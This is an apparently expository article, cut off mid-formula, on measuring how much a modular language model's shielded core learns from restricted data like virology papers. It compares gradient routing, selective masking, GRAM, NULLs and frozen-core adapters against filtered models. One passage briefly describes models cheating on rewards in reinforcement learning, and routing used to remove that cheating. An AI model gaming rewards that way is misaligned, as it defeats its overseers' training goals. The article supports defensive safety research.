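# How much a shielded core model still learns from restricted training data, and how to measure it

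## What a shielded core is and what counts as leakage

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of text. In an ordinary model, any training document can change any parameter. What the model learns from virology papers, for example, gets mixed with everything else it learns, so developers cannot cleanly remove it afterwards.

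Some researchers divide a model's parameters from the start into a core, which stays in every deployed version, and one or more removable modules. They then train the model so that restricted data update only a module. Restricted data are texts whose content the core must not learn, for instance because it is hazardous or because a licence covers only some customers. The rest of the training set is permitted data. This method shields the core from direct updates from restricted data, but it is less clear whether it also keeps the information out of the core, or how to check.

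In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model of this kind on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens of virology papers, about 0.25% of the total. Three other specialist corpora were handled the same way. The virology papers have their own module, with about 49 million extra parameters spread across the network's layers. A developer could delete that module for most users and keep it for a vetted biosecurity lab. The work is experimental, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied the method to any production model. The shield was deliberately loose, so the core still learned from about half of the virology batches. The strict case, in which no virology batch updates the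 core, is simpler to reason about.

### One step of training, with and without a mask

Training proceeds in small steps. In the forward pass the model reads a batch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how bad those predictions were. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.05 costs about 3.0 and a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7. The backward pass then works back through the network and computes the gradient, which says for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter changed a little. An optimiser turns the gradient into a parameter update. The simplest optimiser subtracts the gradient, scaled by a small learning rate η:

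new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w stands for the parameters and L for the average loss over the batch. Common optimisers, such as Adam, also keep running averages of past gradients. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that has finished its main training, usually with a small, narrow dataset.

Now split w into the core c and the virology module m, and suppose the batch contains the sentence "HSV-1 latency is characterized by expression of one viral RNA". The forward pass runs through both parts, so the model can use its general English to predict most of the words. The backward pass computes ∂L/∂c and ∂L/∂m, and an ordinary step would change c and m together. A gradient mask sets ∂L/∂c to zero before the optimiser runs, and with the simple optimiser the step becomes:

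new c = old c
new m = old m − η · ∂L/∂m

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) follows this order, computing all the gradients, zeroing the core's, and then updating the weights. The wider family of methods goes back to *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which blocks gradients at chosen points inside the network and leaves the forward pass unchanged. The core learns from web text as usual. After training, the developer ablates the module, normally by setting m to zero.

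The line "new c = old c" is true of one step but does not cover the thousands that follow, in which the core keeps learning from permitted text, possibly with the changed module switched on. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that every training update depends implicitly on all the updates before it.

### Leakage as a difference between two distributions

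Leakage is any difference that including restricted data in training makes to the core. A developer who trains with the virology papers can't observe this difference directly, because they never see the core that the same run would have produced without those papers. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes the same problem for single documents. Researchers can observe how well a model does on a document it trained on, but they have to estimate how well it would have done without training on it.

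Training also depends on chance, because the starting values of the parameters and the order of the batches are random. A number called the seed fixes both, so a training recipe yields a distribution of possible cores, one for each seed. Call this distribution P(with) when the training data include the virology papers and P(without) when they do not. The core is free of leakage when the two distributions are identical. Bourtoule and colleagues used this form of definition for a neighbouring problem, deleting a user's data from a finished model. They noted the awkward consequence that two models' parameters can differ even when the models were trained on the same data, and can match even when they were not.

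Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) went further in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They showed that one can often replace a batch containing a given document with another batch that produces nearly the same update, so the same finished model could have come from a dataset without the document. They concluded that nobody can prove from the parameters alone that a document was absent from the training data, and that a claim of absence only makes sense as a claim about the training procedure. Dixit (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, answers that such substitutes are so rare that a randomly drawn data point is vanishingly unlikely to be one. Their rarity helps an auditor catch a false claim, but it doesn't make it possible to determine leakage from a single core.

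A filtered reference model, trained in the same way on the permitted data alone, is one draw from P(without). The filtered models of Roland and colleagues differ from their modular model in more than the data. They are ordinary networks with no modules, whereas the modular model had a randomly chosen module switched on for a fifth of its general-text batches. Some of the gap between the two could come from that design rather than from the virology papers. A stricter reference would keep the modules and the schedule and drop only the virology batches.

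Shilov and colleagues use "leakage" more narrowly, for learning from restricted text that the developer failed to label. They measure it by how much of that text an ordinary model would have to read to reach the same loss as the shielded core. Their denominator excludes labelled restricted text, so their measure can be low even when there is leakage in the broader sense.

### Why one pair of runs is not enough

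If a developer trains one model with the virology papers and one without, the cores will almost certainly differ even if the papers have no effect, because a new seed alone produces a different core. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter model that differed only in their seeds had final losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.012 (0.008 × √2), so a gap of 0.02 between the developer's two models would be unremarkable. With five runs of each model, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.005.

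Scores on question-answering benchmarks can vary even more between training runs. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly from seed to seed, even with the order of the data held fixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a fine-tuning project in which the spread from retraining was roughly twice the usual error bar for a 1,000-question test. Some runs also go wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty training runs across five model sizes and found mostly consistent behaviour, with some outliers. A developer with only one run on each side of a comparison cannot tell whether either is an outlier.

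Fixing the seed solves this problem only when the two cores come out identical. If every source of randomness is fixed, training is deterministic, so two cores that match to the last bit would be evidence that the virology papers had no effect at that seed. A difference is much harder to interpret. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes an experiment that changed a single weight at the start of training by the smallest amount the computer can represent. The finished models varied about as much as models from different seeds. So if one virology batch changes the core in its last decimal place, the two cores can end up as different as cores from any two seeds, without either containing more virology than the other. Comparing distributions across seeds separates that kind of drift from a systematic effect.

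Comparing one model trained with the restricted data to one trained without it gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the data's effect, as *TRAP* (2026) points out for tests on individual documents. More runs reduce the noise. *ReScraper* (2026) trained five models on each of two cleaned versions of web text, and the worst run on one version beat the best run on the other. A leakage test needs the same design but is harder, because researchers usually hope to find no difference. Five runs a side can show that leakage on some measure is probably below a certain size, but not that it is zero.

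### Three grades of leakage

A publisher that licensed its archive for one module and a biosecurity team worried about pathogens want different things from the shield, so leakage needs more than one standard. The most sensitive is statistical dependence, which means that P(with) and P(without) differ at all, even if the difference is slight or useless. A detectable trace means that someone with access to the core can tell better than by guessing whether particular documents were in the training data. Usable capability means that the core does better at virology tasks than cores trained on filtered data.

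Models commonly depend on training documents without carrying a detectable trace of them. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six published membership inference tests, which are meant to detect whether a document was in the training data, on open Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models have no shield, so every training document had updated them directly. The tests nevertheless scored between 0.487 and 0.513, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and none of the scores was significantly better than guessing.

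A stronger test can find more traces of training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 reference models for each attack and reached an AUC of 0.699 in their best case with models trained on each document once. For a 489-million-parameter model, they reached only 0.547. Whether a trace is detectable always depends on the test, and usually on how much compute the test uses.

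A model can also retain a trace of a document without gaining capability, because the documents that leave the strongest traces often contain little that is useful to learn. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measures a document's trace as how much better, on average, models perform on it if they trained on it than if they did not. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the documents that scored high across 400 models tended to be unusual: text in capitals, tables, bullet lists, and mixtures of languages. A core could retain a trace of one virology paper's table of sample numbers and be no better at virology. A canary, a made-up string that researchers plant in the training data to test for traces, is the extreme case because it contains no useful information.

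These grades don't always occur in order, though, because a core can gain a capability without keeping a detectable trace of any one document. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a language model trained from the start with differential privacy, which puts a proven limit on the influence of any one unit of data. Its developers detected no memorised training text, yet the model learned to use language, if less well than models without the guarantee. Similarly, a core could learn a virology fact that recurs in a thousand papers even if no single paper leaves a detectable trace. A membership test that detects none of the papers should therefore reassure the publisher more than the biosecurity team, because the core may still have learned the virology in them.

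### When the filtered model knows the answer too

A shielded core can probably explain what a virus is, because web text covers a good deal of school biology. The filtered reference model was trained on the same text, so a correct answer is evidence of leakage only if cores from P(with) give it more often, or with more confidence, than filtered models do.

Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio for their smaller experiment, on children's stories sorted by topic. The ratio is the share of its training run that an ordinary model needed to reach the tested model's loss. Filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, and the modular model with the relevant modules deleted scored 0.77. Because the scores are so close, this measure gives no sign of leakage. Without the filtered models for comparison, 0.77 could be mistaken for a shield that barely works, but it mostly reflects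 how much of any children's story a model can predict from other children's stories. The HSV-1 sentence shows the same pattern in individual words. Deleting the virology module raised the loss on words like "latency", "expression" and "viral", but barely raised it on the ordinary English around them.

The comparison depends on how well permitted data is separated from restricted data. Shilov and colleagues sorted Wikipedia articles by topic, and they expect some articles outside the biology category to contain biology as well. A filtered model also learns from those articles, so its reference score rises along with the core's. The model's starting point matters too. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies gradient masks to an already pretrained model. After the new modules were deleted, the remaining parameters still scored 68.4% on biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice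 test of hazardous knowledge. The masks kept new material out of those parameters but did not remove what the model had already learned. Whether that earlier knowledge counts as leakage depends on whether the "without" history also removes restricted text from the original pretraining.

A core that matches the filtered model counts as having no leakage, but it may still be unsafe. If a model can learn or work out the answer to a dangerous question from the permitted text, a core with no leakage will answer it too. Roland and colleagues found that, on removed domains, larger models fall further behind an ordinary model of the same size but still perform better than smaller models in absolute terms.

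### Where the three views part

Researchers can take three positions on what protecting a core requires. On the routing view, it is enough to send the updates from restricted data to modules, if the core then performs like a filtered model. On the separation view, the developer must train the core on permitted data alone and add the modules afterwards, so that restricted data have no path into it. On the proven-bound view, design and testing are not enough without a mathematical limit of the kind differential privacy supplies. The disagreement is about five questions. The first is whether restricted data can reach the core indirectly, through a module that is active while the core learns from web text. The second is whether matching the loss of filtered models is good enough evidence. The third is how much weight to give a failed membership test. The fourth is whether influence estimation,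 which predicts how a model would change if some training documents had been missing, can find leaks that other tests miss. The fifth is what to conclude when fine-tuning brings the missing knowledge back, since it can do the same in a filtered model.

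## The view that routing updates to modules is protection enough

On the routing view, protection is enough if the model left after ablation performs like a filtered one, even if virology papers affected the core during training. The main argument for this standard is cost. If a developer wants to offer virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code separately, filtering requires a training run for each of the sixteen combinations. Roland and colleagues trained one model with four modules for the cost of a single ordinary run. They compared five of its configurations with filtered models and found similar performance. The virology module also worked as well with the other three switched on as it did alone, even though training never used all four together.

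Filtering also depends on finding the restricted text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flags are hazardous, so using it discards more than 8% of the training data. A classifier that flags fewer documents misses more hazardous ones, and a filtered model learns from all of those. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, argues that routing copes better with such misses, because a model that already has a place for dangerous knowledge is under no pressure to store it again elsewhere. Nardo adds that developers can turn a module down gradually and watch which outputs change. As Roland and colleagues scaled one module's output from zero to full strength, performance on its subject rose to the ordinary model's level, and performance on general text stayed the same.

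A commenter on Nardo's essay estimated a chance of about 63% that a routed network would still learn the unwanted behaviour to a significant degree. The commenter worried that gradients flowing back through the module would teach the same things to earlier layers. Only some versions of the method block these gradients, so judging the objection requires knowing the exact update rules.

### Four sets of update rules

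All the methods modify a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector. One part of the layer, made up of attention heads, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part is a block called an MLP, which works on one token at a time in two steps:

h = f(W₁x + b₁)
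y = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the incoming vector, y is what the block adds to it, and h holds the activations of a few thousand neurons in between. The up-projection matrix W₁ sets how strongly each neuron responds to x, and the down-projection matrix W₂ turns those responses back into a vector of the original size. The biases b₁ and b₂ are constants that training also adjusts, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. A module is typically a group of extra or reserved neurons, along with their parts of W₁ and W₂.

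Cloud and colleagues, who started this line of work in 2024, put the mask on activations. In their general definition, each connection in the network has a weight α for each training example, and the backward pass multiplies the gradient crossing that connection by α. An α of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and an α of 0 blocks it. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, with stories about trees and forests as the restricted data. The module was 64 extra neurons in each of the first five layers. On restricted stories, they set α separately for each word to scale the gradients reaching the original neurons in those layers. For "tree" they used α = −0.75, which pushed the core's neurons away from predicting it. They used about 0.27 for "bird", which also appears in other stories, and 1 for "the". After training, they deleted the extra neurons and repaired the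 damage with a few steps of fine-tuning on permitted stories. The last three layers had no mask, so the tree stories trained them in full.

Restricted text also changes part of the core in the masked layers, because the mask does not cover the down-projection. Updating W₁ requires the gradient at the activations, ∂L/∂h, and a full mask sets that to zero for the core's neurons. The gradient for W₂ has a different form:

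∂L/∂W₂ = (∂L/∂y) hᵀ

The gradient for a single weight is the error at the output it feeds, multiplied by the activation of the neuron it comes from. Neither factor depends on ∂L/∂h. If a core neuron has an activation of 2 and the error at an output is 0.1, the weight between them has a gradient of 0.2 with or without the mask. Restricted text can therefore change how the layer uses the activations of its core neurons, though it can't directly change what those neurons respond to. Shilov and colleagues identified this gap, which also affects the output matrix of the attention heads. They also found that blocking the gradient at an activation stops it from travelling further back, which alters the updates of earlier parameters that the mask was not meant to affect.

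Their own version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), instead zeroes the gradients of the core's parameters, including the down-projections. This also closes the route into earlier layers that the commenter described, at least for labeled text. Their main experiment trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology articles as the restricted data and, in each layer, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons as the module. Biology articles updated only the module. A random tenth of the other articles stood in for text that a developer is sure is unrestricted. For these, training switched the module off in the forward pass so that the core learned to work without it. The remaining nine-tenths trained the core and module together with no mask, and most of the biology that the article classifier had missed ended up in this group.

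Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), uses a random mask to decide which parameters each batch updates. On a virology batch, the forward pass uses the core and the virology module. The batch always updates the module, and it updates the core with probability p_as. A permitted batch always updates the core, and with probability p_cr it also activates and updates a randomly chosen module.

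The second probability, p_cr, addresses the side effect that attaching a module can make the core worse on permitted text. In tests on children's stories with p_cr = 0, the core reached a compute ratio of 0.98 on permitted stories by itself but 0.87 with a module attached, because the modules had never trained on ordinary text. With p_cr = 1, the core never trained alone, came to depend on the modules, and dropped to 0.79 after ablation. With p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without a module. The main children's-stories model used p_as = 0.3 and p_cr = 0.5, and the 800-million-parameter model used p_as = 0.5 and p_cr = 0.2.

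*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) uses no gradient masks. Each layer of its models, called NULLs, has 500 core neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons. The title of a Wikipedia article seeds a random number generator, which picks 100 sinks for that article. When the model trains on the article, the core neurons and those 100 sinks are active, and all of them learn from it. With about six million articles, each sink is shared by roughly 75,000 of them, so only the combination of sinks is specific to an article. To unlearn an article, a developer stops activating its combination.

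Another recent variant, *Learn to be Unlearned*, keeps the full forward pass and the masks but learns how to assign text to modules. It groups training text by meaning and trains a small router to select the block of parameters that each group mainly updates. Afterwards, it applies a conventional unlearning method to the relevant block alone rather than deleting it.

| Method | Restricted text with a label | Permitted text | Restricted text without a label | Removal |
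|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Updates the module; weakened, blocked or reversed gradients at core neurons in chosen layers; other layers learn normally | Updates core and module | Treated as permitted | Delete the added neurons, then fine-tune briefly |
| SGTM (Shilov and colleagues) | Updates the module only | Module off for text known to be permitted; otherwise updates both | Updates core and module | Set the module to zero |
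| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | Always updates the module; updates the core with probability p_as | Always updates the core; also one random module with probability p_cr | Updates the core and all modules | Leave the module out |
| NULLs (Ghosal and colleagues) | Updates the core and the source's sinks | Same rule, with different sinks | Does not arise, since every text has a source | Stop activating the source's sinks, or set them to zero |

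### Restricted text that nobody labelled

Routing should have its biggest advantage over filtering on restricted documents that the labelling missed, and its supporters attribute this to absorption. In Cloud and colleagues' account, labelled virology text first builds useful features in the module, such as neurons that respond to the names of viruses. When an unlabelled virology paper comes up, the module is active and those features already help to predict the paper's words. The model then makes smaller errors on the paper, so the core has less to learn from it.

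The loss formula gives a rough idea of how much less the core learns. With a loss of −log p, the error signal that starts the backward pass at the correct word is proportional to 1 − p. If the core alone would give "latency" a probability of 0.05 and the module raises that to 0.5, the signal falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The core still receives its share of the remaining gradient, because an unlabelled paper has no mask. Absorption should therefore slow the core's learning without stopping it. It also works only if the module is active on text that trains the core, which carries its own risks.

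Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design that replaces each MLP with separate experts and runs each text through only one of them. DEMix's removable expert therefore never sees unlabelled tree stories and cannot learn from them. Whenever some labels were missing, deleting that expert improved DEMix's predictions on tree stories. The remaining expert had learned about trees from the unlabelled stories and had seen far more text overall. Cloud and colleagues' own method did better than filtering at every level of missing labels they tried. With half of the tree stories labelled, Nardo puts the rise in loss on them at about 0.5, against 0.3 for filtering. With a quarter labelled, the figures are 0.25 and 0.15. However, the method also worsened performance on permitted stories, and did so more as more text was routed.

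Labels can also be incomplete because they cover only a narrow part of a subject. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one entry of the vector that runs through the layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida. The entry had clearly become associated with related words, though this doesn't show that the rest of the network hadn't learned them too.

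Their larger virology test is closer to the question. They routed twenty words, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons damaged the model everywhere, and the loss rose slightly more on web text (by 1.94) than on virology (by 1.69). A specific effect appeared only after some fine-tuning, first on web text and then on two virology documents. The loss was then still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology, but only 0.03 higher on web text. Leaving the twenty words out of the calculation barely changed the virology figure, which fell to 0.17. So the module did hold more than the labelled words, but the evidence comes from a model that had to be fine-tuned after the deletion before the effect was visible.

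Shilov and colleagues varied the quality of the labels more systematically. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted data, and simulated classifiers with different error rates. SGTM was better than filtering at removing Spanish in most settings where the classifier missed some of the Spanish data, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of that data. SGTM had no advantage when the classifier missed nothing. It was also somewhat worse at English in most settings, so a developer with very good labels would lose some English performance for little or no benefit.

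The same researchers also looked for absorption in the gradients. They ran new English and Spanish stories through a 64-million-parameter model already trained with perfect labels, with all masks off. For each story they computed the relative gradient norm, |∇θ|/|θ|, the size of the gradient for a group of parameters divided by the size of those parameters. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the module than in the core, while English stories produced larger ones in the core. The module's relative gradients were also much larger for Spanish than for English.

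The core's relative gradients, by contrast, were almost as large for Spanish as for English, so by this measure Spanish text could still change the core. Dividing by |θ| also understates the core's share of the gradient. The module had 1/32 of the attention heads and MLP neurons. If weights are of similar size throughout, the core's norm is about √31, or 5.6, times the module's, and equal relative gradients would mean that the core's total gradient was also about 5.6 times the module's.

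Shilov and colleagues accept that this is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which removal worked almost as well with up to 20% of the Spanish unlabelled. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, which seems likely. A large gradient might change how the core works with the module without teaching the core any Spanish it could use alone. But they did not measure direction. The test also provides little evidence about early training, when the module has not yet specialised and absorption should be weakest.

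Roland and colleagues ran a larger test than the bilingual one, using 400-million-parameter models and the four specialist subjects, with half of the labels removed. Filtering treated every unlabelled document as permitted, as did a method that trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small add-on matrices, on top of a finished core. GRAM turned on all its modules for unlabelled batches and let those batches update everything. On the removed subjects, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60, against 0.85 for both of the other methods. It did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

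That is a large difference, with three runs per method and margins of about 0.01, but it is less clear that absorption explains it. The modules were active in so many batches that the core may have come to rely on them, in which case deleting them would itself have caused damage. The score of 0.96 on general text is evidence against broad damage, but it doesn't rule out damage confined to the specialist subjects. Roland and colleagues treat absorption as a candidate explanation that still needs a direct test. They also had to redesign the network for this experiment, shrinking each module from 10% of the ordinary MLP's width to 1.25%.

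The mask alone can't explain the result either. All the unlabelled restricted batches updated the core, and so did about half of the labelled ones, since p_as was 0.5. More than half of the restricted text in that run therefore reached the core through ordinary gradients, but the ablated model still did far worse on restricted text than a model trained on data filtered with the same missing labels.

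### How much of the work the mask does

If a core can take that many direct updates and still lack the subject, the mask might matter less than the name "gradient routing" suggests. The simplest test is to train without the mask. Cloud and colleagues trained a control model this way, with the same extra neurons, deletion and repair, and deleting the neurons had a negligible effect. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and can find ways to cheat. They sent updates from detected cheating into one of two add-on modules and deleted it after training, which left almost no cheating. When they trained without routing, deleting the same module left a substantial amount.

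Both controls removed the only thing that set the module apart. The extra neurons were active on all of the main training text and learned from all of it, so nothing caused knowledge of one subject to concentrate in them. The controls show that something has to set the module apart. A mask is one way to do that, and another is to switch the module on mainly for its own subject, as GRAM and NULLs do.

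GRAM can be used to test selective switching without the mask, since setting p_as to 1 removes the mask and leaves the switching in place. Roland and colleagues tested a range of p_as values on children's stories, with three runs at each value. With no mask, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.89 on the removed topics, compared with 1 for an ordinary model and 0.78 for filtered models. Selective switching alone therefore lowered the ratio about half as much as filtering did, although brief fine-tuning raised it to 0.97. With a complete mask (p_as = 0), the ratio fell to 0.69, lower than with filtering.

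Some of that last drop occurred because the model was weaker overall. Performance on permitted stories also fell, from 0.97 with no mask to 0.90 with a complete mask, and the module's performance on its own subject fell from 1.04 to 0.88. Roland and colleagues therefore recommend a p_as of 0.3 to 0.5. Letting some restricted batches into the core improves the shared model, and up to that point the removed topics stay about as hard for it as for a filtered model.

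In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model, the core may have had more direct training on virology than a model with no shield. They sampled the 40 million tokens of virology at three times the normal rate, and half of those batches updated the core. Taken at face value, that comes to 60 million tokens' worth of virology updates (40 × 3 × 0.5), compared with 40 million for an ordinary model that reads each paper once. But the virology module was active during every one of those updates, so the core learned to correct the errors the two made together, and what it learned may be of little use without the module. The method could therefore score well after ablation even if the core still contains a good deal of information about the papers.

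In experiments on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues found a clearer role for the mask. They compared full SGTM with looser versions that let biology articles update either the down-projections alone or the down-projections and all the attention heads. The looser models were better at general knowledge, but for a given level of general knowledge they retained more biology than either full SGTM or filtered models. Masking activations, as Cloud and colleagues did, gave a trade-off about as good as simple filtering but was very inefficient. The finished model had progressed roughly as far as a filtered model had after a fifth of its training.

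A strict mask also weakens the module. With its module switched on, the full SGTM model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, so the vetted biosecurity lab would get a poor tool. A version with a larger module, which also let biology data update the down-projections and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), raised this to 70%. But after ablation, that version was still as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 12% of the compute, compared with 5% for filtering and about 1% for full SGTM. A developer therefore has to trade some of the module's capability for a cleaner core when both come from the same run.

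The mask also doesn't remove what the model learned before the mask was applied. To remove hazardous biology knowledge from a pretrained model, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* adds two mechanisms, one that keeps the new modules inactive on general text and one that steers hazardous text towards them. When the mask was combined with only one of these, the remaining model still scored 65.9% or 70.2% on the hazardous-knowledge test, depending on which was used. Both scores are about the same as with the mask alone.

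NULLs are the best evidence that a model can separate information without any mask. With an article's sinks turned off, the model recalled facts found only in that article about as poorly as a model retrained without the article. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to interference. Training on a fact updates both the core neurons and the article's sinks. Before the model sees that article again, every other article has also updated the core neurons, and those updates tend to overwrite the fact. Only about 1.25% of the other articles use any given sink, so the fact survives better there. Once the sinks can predict the fact, the core has little error left to learn from, and whatever it did learn fades.

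One of their experiments supports this account. When they made articles share more of their sinks, which increases interference in the sinks, the gap between the unlearned model and the retrained one widened slightly. Two features of the tests limit what we can conclude from them about a shielded core. The researchers switched an article off by turning on the sinks of the most similar article instead, so they never tested the 500 core neurons alone. They also trained their Wikipedia model on the whole corpus seven times, which gave each fact several chances to be stored in its sinks, whereas Roland and colleagues trained for a single pass.

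The larger difference is in what each method has to remove. NULLs are designed to keep any fact that appears in several sources, because repetition lets the core retain it. That suits a publisher who wants one article withdrawn, but the biosecurity team needs to remove virology that recurs across many papers. In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source, and again the model with those sinks off resembled one that had never been trained on them. But a scientific field overlaps with permitted text much more than a series of novels does, and its main facts come up thousands of times, so interference would probably do less to keep the core from learning that field. In the GRAM sweep, switching without a mask removed only about half of what filtering did, which fits that reading, but the sweep used children's stories, and nobody has repeated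 it on virology.

Supporters of routing are relaxed about stray gradients in the core. Training a large model usually involves adding up gradients from several small batches before each update, and a sum can mix restricted and permitted batches. Roland and colleagues call the flow of restricted gradients into the core "largely benign", because the core is large and p_as lets many of them in anyway. They worry more about ordinary text diluting the modules. At 200 million parameters, they compared their older procedure with one that keeps every sum separate. Separating the sums raised the modules' compute ratio on their own subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, while the score on removed subjects went from 0.70 to 0.69. By the standard of the routing view, the change made almost no difference to the core, though this was a single run. A publisher whose licence forbids any training of the core on its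 archive would still need separate sums and a p_as of zero.

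## The view that the core must be trained apart from restricted data

On the separation view, the developer should finish the core before using any restricted data. The core then depends only on the permitted data, the training code and the seed, so P(with) and P(without) are the same distribution. No one needs to run five trainings on each side or a membership test, because the core is itself a filtered model. A gradient mask can give the same result within a single run, but only under conditions that someone has to check. With separate training, the developer can easily show that the core was finished first, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its parameters before a publisher hands over its archive.

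The rule has to cover the developer's choices as well as the gradients. If a developer trains several cores and keeps the one on which a virology module works best, the virology papers have influenced the core without updating its parameters. Milder cases are easy to miss. Roland and colleagues chose learning rates and batch sizes by training ordinary models on all the data and scoring them half on general text and half on the four restricted subjects. They then used the resulting settings for every model, including those trained only on permitted data. A few such settings can carry very little information about virology, but a comparison with filtered models could not detect even that small influence, since the filtered models used the same settings.

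### Non-interference

Computer security has had a name for this standard since the 1980s. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, described a computer as a machine that takes commands from users one at a time and shows each user some output. One group of users is non-interfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To state this exactly, let w be any sequence of commands, let P(w) be the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees at the end. The group does not interfere with u if, for every sequence w,

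out(w, u) = out(P(w), u)

For instance, if the group creates a secret file, a user outside the group who asks for it must still be told that it doesn't exist. According to SRI, the research institute where they worked, the idea became a formal basis for military security policies.

If the commands are training batches, deleting the restricted ones gives a filtered training run. But comparing the core with filtered models covers only one dataset and a few seeds. Non-interference has to hold for every possible sequence of batches, which testing can't establish, so the design has to guarantee it.

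Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, adapted the definition to trained models. They divide the training set D into security domains, such as one for each of a company's code repositories, and give each user a policy a that lists the domains the user may draw on. M_D(a, x) is the distribution of outputs when a model trained on D answers the query x under that policy. The model satisfies non-interference if, for every query and any two training sets D and D′ that agree on the domains in a,

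M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

If the developer replaced the virology papers with cookery books and retrained the model, every output probability would have to stay exactly the same for a user with access only to web text. Where training is random, both runs must use the same seed. Tiwari and colleagues also define a looser version, in which the probabilities may differ by a factor of up to e^ε, but they leave designs that meet it to future work.

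The definition covers only the core's outputs. In principle, a core could satisfy it and still contain virology knowledge that never affects an answer, and someone with access to the parameters might recover that knowledge by fine-tuning. A core finished before any training on restricted data meets the stricter standard, because its parameters don't depend on that data either.

Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that their approach does not stop anyone from inferring secret information from authorised information, so a core that works out a virology fact from permitted biology breaks no rule. They also warned that proving a design secure is not enough, because someone must check that the code follows the design. In Roland and colleagues' older procedure, for example, the code departed from a simple rule by summing gradients from a mix of restricted and permitted batches.

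### What restricted data can change in each design

The simplest design is a frozen core with adapters, which Roland and colleagues built for comparison with GRAM. They trained a core on permitted data, froze it, and then trained one low-rank adapter for each restricted subject, on an equal mix of that subject and permitted text. Where the core has a weight matrix W, the model with its adapter uses

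W + BA

B and A are thin matrices. In the 800-million-parameter model, W had about 10 million entries, and B and A together had about 1 million. Training on virology papers can change only B and A, and removing the adapter restores W exactly. AdapterSwap, a system described in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), similarly keeps a separate adapter for each access level.

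A developer with four subjects can choose the adapters by hand, but Tiwari and colleagues had fifty domains, each a Reddit forum, so they needed a gate to pick the few adapters relevant to a query. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts, the gate learns from all the training data, so its choice among the permitted experts could leak information about a forbidden domain. Tiwari and colleagues therefore avoided joint training. Their basic gate computes an embedding of the user's text, a vector that summarises its content, and compares it with the average embedding of each domain the user may access.

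A faster version of the gate seems to fall short of the paper's own definition of strict non-interference, which allows no leak from forbidden domains. This version groups similar domains into clusters and searches only the cluster nearest to the query. The gate recomputes the centre of each cluster from the accessible domains alone, but the grouping uses every domain. New documents in a forbidden domain could therefore move an accessible domain to another cluster and change which adapters are used for a query. Such a leak would be slight and would not affect the core.

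Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, extended separation to data that never leave their owner. They trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text, then simulated seven data owners with collections such as news, code and mathematics. Each owner copies the public model's MLPs to make an expert and trains that expert on local data. The public MLPs and attention layers stay frozen but active during this training, so every expert learns to work with the same model. The developer can then combine the experts into one network, here with 37 billion parameters. In a smaller trial with four experts, the average score on 24 tasks fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when the experts trained without the public model alongside them.

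FlexOlmo's router has a row of numbers rᵢ for each expert and scores that expert on a token's vector x as

rᵢ · x + bᵢ

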